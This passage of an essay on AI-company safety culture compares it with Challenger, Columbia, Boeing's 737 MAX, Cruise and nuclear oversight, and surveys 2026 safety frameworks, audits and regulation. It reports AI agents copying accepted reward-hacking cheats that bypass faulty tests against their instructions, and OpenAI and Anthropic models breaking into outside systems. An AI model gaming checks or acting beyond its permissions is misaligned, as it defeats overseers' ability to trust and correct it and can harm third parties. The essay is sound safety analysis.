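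AI companies have had no catastrophes, but they have been building powerful agents for only a short time, so their record is weak evidence about the risk of one. They can learn more from their incidents if staff ask why a barrier failed and don't just note that the damage was small.

### The same mistake with foam

NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly again for 32 months. The shuttles then made 87 flights in a row without losing a crew. In January 2003, during the launch of the shuttle *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. Investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and knocked out a hole about 40 centimetres wide.

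The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit it during launch, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures. It had caused only minor damage, so managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a piece of foam dented one of the boosters. NASA asked for an explanation but postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, and managers did not pursue the request.

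The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with it as the foam did. Vaughan helped the board compare the accident with *Challenger*. NASA had learned a great deal about O-rings from *Challenger*, but it had not learned to distrust a familiar fault. After *Columbia*, crews inspected their heat shields in orbit, and the last 22 flights returned safely. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, there would have been an 80 percent chance of all 22 returning safely.

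### Can an organisation stay alert?

Sociologists disagree about whether NASA could have done better. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot follow at the time, which Perrow called complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next and operators have little chance to step in.

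Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each of these faults was minor, and the operators' decision made sense given what they could see.

Perrow thought more safety equipment would not necessarily help, because it adds parts that can interact. He thought better management would not necessarily help either, because a complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, a tightly coupled one needs everyone to follow a central plan without delay, and no organisation could do both. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought people could live with chemical plants and airliners and make them safer.

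Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, looked at organisations that would be expected to have frequent disasters but do not. With the psychologist Karl Weick, they studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover land jets on a moving deck, sometimes less than a minute apart. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" could combine central control with local discretion, which Perrow thought impossible. In routine work, a carrier's crew obeyed a strict hierarchy. When something went wrong, whoever knew most took over, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

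These organisations also worked hard to prevent complacency. Weick tells of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who lost a tool on the deck and reported it. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the crew sent the ship's aircraft to land elsewhere until they found it. The next day the ship's officers commended the sailor at a ceremony. Thiokol's engineers were treated in nearly the opposite way. But a carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and sees its small mistakes straight away, and it is harder to stay alert to a failure nobody in the organisation has seen.

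Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he explained that the optimists' theory seemed likely to hold there, because the military had enormous resources, strict discipline and every reason to be careful, and had never detonated a nuclear weapon by accident. Sagan searched the archives for near misses and found far more than he had expected.

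One near miss occurred during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. He set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At a base in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Pilots were already starting down the runway when an officer drove out with his lights flashing to stop them.

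In 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American radar station at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force had it circling there so that the crew could check whether the station was intact if communications failed. If the aircraft had hit the station, the loss of contact might have looked like a Soviet attack, so a precaution against a false alarm had created a new way to cause one, much as Perrow would have predicted.

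Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He added that officials often hid near misses or blamed individuals for them, so their organisations learned less than they could have. La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had never promised error-free organisations or said that the ones they studied were easy to copy. None of Sagan's cases led to an accidental war or nuclear explosion. Somebody usually caught the error, as the officer on the runway did, which may have been due to high reliability or to luck. We can't tell which from the number of accidents, just as we couldn't tell from 24 safe shuttle flights whether the shuttle was reliable or lucky.

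Both theories apply to AI companies. Hundreds of agents leaving notes for one another, as OpenAI's did, form a complex system in Perrow's sense. The coupling is looser than in a reactor because a company can halt a model on its own computers and take two weeks to think, while a reactor's fuel stays dangerously hot after shutdown. The coupling becomes tight when agents act faster than staff can respond. AI companies also get frequent practice handling small failures, as aircraft carrier crews do, though each new model may fail in ways the last one did not.

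### Looking for drift at AI companies

Several people now argue that AI companies are repeating NASA's mistake. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) identifies four mechanisms behind the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. First, under pressure from competition or a schedule, people come to see safety work as an obstacle, until anyone who wants to wait has to prove the danger. Second, people treat past success as proof of safety. Third, information fails to pass between departments. Fourth, outside overseers come to rely on the organisation they oversee.

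Barkett and colleagues find all four at AI companies. Each model a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one, even though the next one is more capable. Companies also write, run and enforce most of their own tests. A company could drift even if everyone acted in good faith and completed every step of its safety process.

They compared cases and measured nothing inside an AI company. They chose three disasters partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. If, for example, nine in ten organisations that have a disaster drifted beforehand, but eight in ten that never have one also drift, finding drift at an AI company would hardly change the estimated odds of a disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics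 in every industry it covered, including aviation and rail. That makes it more likely that AI companies drift too, but aviation and rail are also examples of industries that can drift and still be very safe.

The proposed remedies make sense even if the diagnosis is uncertain. Barkett and colleagues want companies to treat earlier releases as precedent rather than proof of safety, and to produce new safety evidence for each generation of models. They also want someone to answer safety objections in writing and pass them up a separate chain of management. OpenAI's rule on dissenting reports does part of this.

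In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (July 2026) also compare cases, and they draw similar lessons from older disasters. (AUC is a common score for how well an AI model sorts things into categories.) They argue that people usually knew about the hazard before a disaster and did not act on it. They think AI developers test models as if safety belonged to a single component, when accidents can happen even if every component works as specified. For example, American hospitals used a model to choose patients for extra care. Its developers were worried about racial bias, but they used past spending to measure how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

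Their paper does not fit neatly on either side of the debate between Pinker and Russell. Much like Pinker, they reject talk of existential risk from future AI and deny that AI is so alien that engineers must reinvent safety from scratch. But they don't find existing practice reassuring. They describe an industry that is always rushed and in which nobody wants bad news, and they recommend senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong.

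### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026.

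Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thinks this can't go on because failures are inevitable with such an approach and the stakes rise as the technology becomes more capable, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices but have too little time to be careful between launches, much as Vaughan described NASA's engineers.

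Robinson thought the recent escapes were typical of a place with such "speed and flexibility", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants and airports, with slow planning and defence in depth against human error. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his argument that new rules and laws would not be enough because the trouble lies in the culture. He said the same on American public radio to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

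OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These steps are relevant, but most of them concern equipment and procedures, and Robinson's complaint was about how people work.

Robinson knew the safety reports better than almost anyone, so his opinion deserves some weight, though it is one person's account. 爱范儿 found readers who thought his essay the best of its kind, and others who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they had sold. The strongest evidence against his view is that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and paused its most advanced training that same fortnight. A company deep in the drift Vaughan described would probably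 have found reasons to carry on. But OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed only weeks earlier. NASA was also careful after *Challenger*, and staying careful was harder years later, when nothing had gone wrong for a long time.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, made a similar complaint before Robinson did. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). No catastrophe followed, which makes the next warning easier to discount. In 1984, NASA's managers could likewise have dismissed worries about the seals because no catastrophe had happened yet.

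A company also needs staff to keep raising problems. Shortly before Robinson's essay, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. 爱范儿 describes them as alignment and safety researchers. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that outsiders could not judge the decision without knowing what kind of information it involved. The company may have been right, since no organisation can let staff share secrets freely. But colleagues who don't know the details may become more hesitant to speak up.

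### Safe because the models are weak

People can also credit a good safety record to the wrong safeguard. Kroll and colleagues use the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of whom died. Its maker had reused software from an earlier machine with a good record. That record had come largely from hardware that shut off the beam when the software made a mistake, and the designers left most of that hardware out of the Therac-25.

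METR thinks something similar about Anthropic. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low, up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

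If METR is right, people have been safe because the models' capabilities were limited, and Anthropic is working to remove those limits. Each new model is more capable than the last, so a year without a catastrophe gives little reason to expect another such year. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

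Anthropic relies partly on its record, arguing that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also examines how it trained the models and tests them for misalignment, and it warns that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In 2025 METR also relied on experience with previous models, and on limited capabilities, when it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low. This was sensible for a model only a little more capable than the ones before it, but it becomes less so as the increases in capability between models get larger.

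A record may also look clean because nobody has looked closely. When Anthropic searched its test runs in July for break-ins like OpenAI's, it missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. For seven months the company had reason to think its record was better than it was. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Researchers on high-reliability organisations admire this sort of effort, though Claude did the second stage of the search, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out.

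Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents shows how easily a company can play down a warning. In a letter to Congress, it attributed them to a misconfigured test environment and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this explanation. The environment was misconfigured, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. But this does not explain why the models went as far as they did, much as "within the expected range" did not explain why hot gas was reaching the seals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, conceded that the company could have handled the letter better, and defended its overall record by listing safety decisions that had cost it money. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

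### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

AI agents now do part of this work. Mowshowitz quotes a critic whose worries about Anthropic include Claude "leading" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. A company's working habits therefore depend partly on what its agents learn from one another, and agents can pick up a bad habit much faster than NASA's managers did.

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested this in 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The agents were told not to work around a test and to report any task they could not complete. They could still cheat by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected.

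Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents who saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file, which showed them how to do it, also cheated.

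Vaid also had honest agents post warnings in the team's chat that the test was faulty and the rule still applied. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the file showed a cheat with no label, but 82 percent cheated if the check had already accepted it. Thiokol's engineers faced the same difficulty in 1986. By the time they objected, NASA had repeatedly approved flights with damaged seals. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

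The agents' behavior resembles NASA's only in part. NASA's engineers used tests and calculations to justify each step to themselves and believed they were flying safely, whereas the agents broke a rule they had been given. Many of the agents wrote that this seemed to be allowed because the check accepted it. The experiments also cover only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they show how readily cheating spreads but not how often it starts in a real company.

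The models differed a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that training can make a model much more resistant to cheating. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Developers can replace their agents several times a day at little cost, a remedy that NASA lacked. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so most of the increase disappeared. But replacement agents will usually read the same shared code and records, which may still contain an accepted cheat.

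## Commercial pressure and enforcement from outside

NASA felt pressure to keep to its launch schedule even though it had no competitors, and AI companies have several. In their first premise, the defenders treat commercial incentives as a reason for companies to be safe, because a company that hurts people loses money and reputation. But aircraft makers, reactor operators and taxi companies also answer to inspectors, insurers and courts, so their good safety records may be due as much to outside enforcement as to their engineers' habits.

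### Boeing and the FAA

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus that burned less fuel than the Boeing 737. A new design would have taken most of a decade, so Boeing put bigger engines on the 737, which had first flown in 1967, and called it the 737 MAX. The engines made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically, and let the software rely on a single sensor although the aircraft carried two.

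Boeing promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had agreed to take $1 million off each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines if the training proved necessary. This gave Boeing a reason to present the MCAS software as a minor change, and the company left it out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. Much the same thing happened in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing another 157.

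The FAA had approved the design, but it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The people who build a system understand it best, and American aircraft became extremely safe under this arrangement, but it failed on the MAX. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during testing, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change, according to the congressional committee that investigated. The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who did this checking, in which 39 percent of respondents had perceived undue pressure. One engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, but Boeing still went ahead with one sensor.

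After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and the company paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. If losses on that scale did not change Boeing's habits in five years, the prospect of losing money is a weaker safeguard than the first premise assumes.

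### How the nuclear operators policed one another

American nuclear companies have a better record of regulating themselves. Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose history Joseph Rees tells in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). They founded it because they feared that another bad accident at any plant could close them all.

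About every two years, the institute sends some 20 inspectors, many borrowed from other companies, to each plant for around two weeks. They watch people work, question them and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The institute keeps the grades from the public, which makes staff more willing to talk, but it tells the chief executives, in front of one another, how they rank. The operators' mutual insurer charges more to insure plants with poor grades.

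Shame and insurance premiums were not always enough to make a plant improve. For years the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose managers promised improvements and made few. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then wrote to the company's directors blaming senior management, and the top two executives left. The institute had found the problem first, but its criticism had far more effect after the regulator closed the plant.

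The law also makes each operator pay for the others' mistakes. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute to a common fund. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the act also caps what the industry pays, and that capping liability does not limit the harm.

The average American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the late 1990s. The government tightened its own rules over the same period, so the institute deserves only part of the credit. The institute also missed problems, including one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water.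 The owner had persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection by several weeks so that the plant could keep running.

### Cruise loses its permit

Driverless taxis are a newer business, in which two well-funded companies compete using software that learns from data. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over, which it was programmed to do after a collision. Cruise played a video of the crash to regulators but did not tell them about the dragging, and some of them said they had not seen that part of the video.

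Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers. The chief executive resigned, the company cut about a quarter of its staff, and at the end of 2024 General Motors gave up on the taxis after spending more than $10 billion on them. Federal fines totaled only about $2 million, so nearly all the damage came from losing the permit and the public's trust.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded more slowly and is still in business. It reported that over 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same cities, and about 80 percent fewer causing any injury. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the insurer Swiss Re looked at an earlier 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims. The 127 million miles were still less than half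 of the 275 million that RAND's formula requires before a company can conclude much about deaths. In December 2025, Waymo had to recall its software because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses.

This case supports the defenders, because the more careful company won with a product that seems much safer than the human drivers it replaces. But Cruise caused harm on a public street, in front of witnesses, and needed a permit that officials could withdraw in a day. California could not have done the same to OpenAI in July, because AI companies don't need a permit to train a model.

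### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have instead written their own rules. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. These policies typically set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did this for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

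The low marks could simply reflect how young the field is. To test this, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion, which gives the score a company would get by copying its peers' best practices.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Safeguards | 21 percent | 54 percent |
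| Identifying risks | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Analysing risks | 17 percent | 28 percent |
| Overall | 18 percent | 51 percent |

All companies find it hard to analyse risks, which is consistent with the excuse that the field is young. But they fall furthest short of what others already do in governance, where steps such as appointing an auditor require no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies hedge their largest promises, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". The study scored written frameworks rather than conduct, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

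Several companies assess their risks relative to their rivals'. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, disclose the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that OpenAI's caution achieves less once a similar model is already available. The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but if every company had the same clause, each would need to be only slightly stricter than the least careful one.

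Fortune (2025) found experts split over this version of the policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed an update that nobody had strictly required, but complained that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models.

OpenAI's policy rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The company promised to "halt further development" at that point until it had specified strong enough safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked whether OpenAI had reached that point. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought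 it looked "awfully like" it had. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed on a plain reading of the policy, but conceded that nobody could say whether the flaws used in the attack covered "all severity levels". OpenAI said it was conducting a review and did not answer the question.

It was the second such dispute in six months. In February the critics had said that OpenAI skipped misalignment safeguards that its policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models able to work alone for long periods. That condition appears in the policy's description of the risk but not in the list of safeguards beside it, so both readings are possible. By November OpenAI had itself classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and released it. The 2025 policy allows this once adequate safeguards are in place, but OpenAI decides what is adequate.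 An aircraft maker would be in a similar position if it could interpret its own airworthiness rules, as Boeing nearly could.

Anthropic went further. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not, and promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic may well have been right about that, but it had made the promise for exactly the situation in which keeping it would hurt its business.

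The decision came up again in November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Steven Pinker. His signature is hard to reconcile with confidence that engineers' ordinary habits are enough, though it does not mean he now expects a catastrophe. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January, Anthropic argues that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. The company's first place in SaferAI's ranking gives this some support, though its score was 34 percent.

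### What outsiders can enforce

Some of these promises now have legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is a quarter of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the July break-in.

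The fine also depends on which promises a company puts in the document that the law covers. For OpenAI, that document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. It describes its top tier of hacking ability in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. In its section on safeguards, however, OpenAI promises to withhold a model from deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable, which is a much weaker commitment than halting development.

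The European Union has more power. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and make them withdraw a model from the European market. But in early 2025 the EU dropped a proposed directive on AI liability.

The American government has no such law, but it has shown that it can stop a release. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to voluntarily show officials their best models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in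 practice. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the process, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials can still use a secret standard to block a dangerous model, but developers can't design to it and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

Congress could replace this with something more like the FAA. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of them law by early December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties,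 and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Courts can act without a new law. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI might answer that it did what other AI companies do, but American judges have not always accepted that defence. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for having no working radio receiver, even though few tugs had one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, they argue, voluntary AI standards can acquire legal force, because a court may treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

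OpenAI has also made promises to state officials. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let the company restructure. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission, not its investors, when deciding questions of safety and security.

### Inspectors with a limited pass

In September 2026 the White House tried something closer to the nuclear operators' institute. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the companies agreed to independent audits and strong internal controls. President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi,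 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The nuclear operators did police each other, but a regulator could also close their plants and an insurer charged them for bad grades.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside four AI companies, with access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues still found, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. They propose four levels of audit. At the first, the highest that AI companies have allowed so far, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Brundage,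 Dreksler and colleagues also want independent checks on the auditors and alternatives to having a company pay for its own inspection, an arrangement that was part of the problem at Boeing.

On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that month that such assessments should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear route for raising alarms. OpenAI began more modestly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

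- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
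- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask for access to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

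The terms on publication are better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, and thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

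Four months is far longer than the nuclear institute's inspectors spend at a plant, but those inspectors can question whoever is on shift, and a bad grade costs the plant money. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or their findings have little influence on decisions.

### When several companies can build the same system

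AI companies have a financial incentive to prevent accidents, since they have seen what the MAX cost Boeing and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit of its own, but this incentive weakens as the possible accident grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause $10 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save the world $10 billion on average, but it would save the owners only $1 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. A company that considers only its own losses would not pay for it. Insurance could narrow the gap if insurers set premiums by the quality of a company's safeguards, but Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks altogether.

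Competition adds a problem that a company can't solve by being careful. If the leader stops work for a year and its nearest rival is six months behind, the world gains at most six months before somebody else has the same system, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The pause does more good if the leader uses the time to find a remedy that others adopt, or if its rivals take the pause as a warning and stop too, but the leader can't count on either. Kaplan's reasoning is therefore sound for each company separately, but if all of them follow it, no company pauses.

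The companies' leaders seem to understand this. Apollo Research notes that several of them called in September for "pacing the frontier", with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to PBS, many of the executives at the White House that month had asked for a slowdown. These requests are unusual, since Boeing never asked the FAA to slow down both itself and Airbus, and they count in the companies' favour. They are also an admission that one company's safety culture isn't enough. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were also courting the public and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei complains that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

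The nuclear operators restrained one another under easier conditions. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies, so a company lost no customers to the others by sharing its methods or stopping for repairs. Every operator also needed a government licence, so the institute could reach all of them. The White House accord, by contrast, has six members, all American, and a new company or a Chinese one can build a frontier model without joining.

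## Whether safety practice can keep up with AI progress

The nuclear operators also had plenty of time. They spent almost two decades reducing their unplanned shutdowns, and most of the reactors stayed the same, so what operators learned in 1980 was still useful in 1998. AI companies replace their best models every couple of months. The argument's fourth premise, that developers have time to correct their faults, depends on how fast AI is changing and how much of each lesson still applies to new models.

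### How a lesson goes out of date

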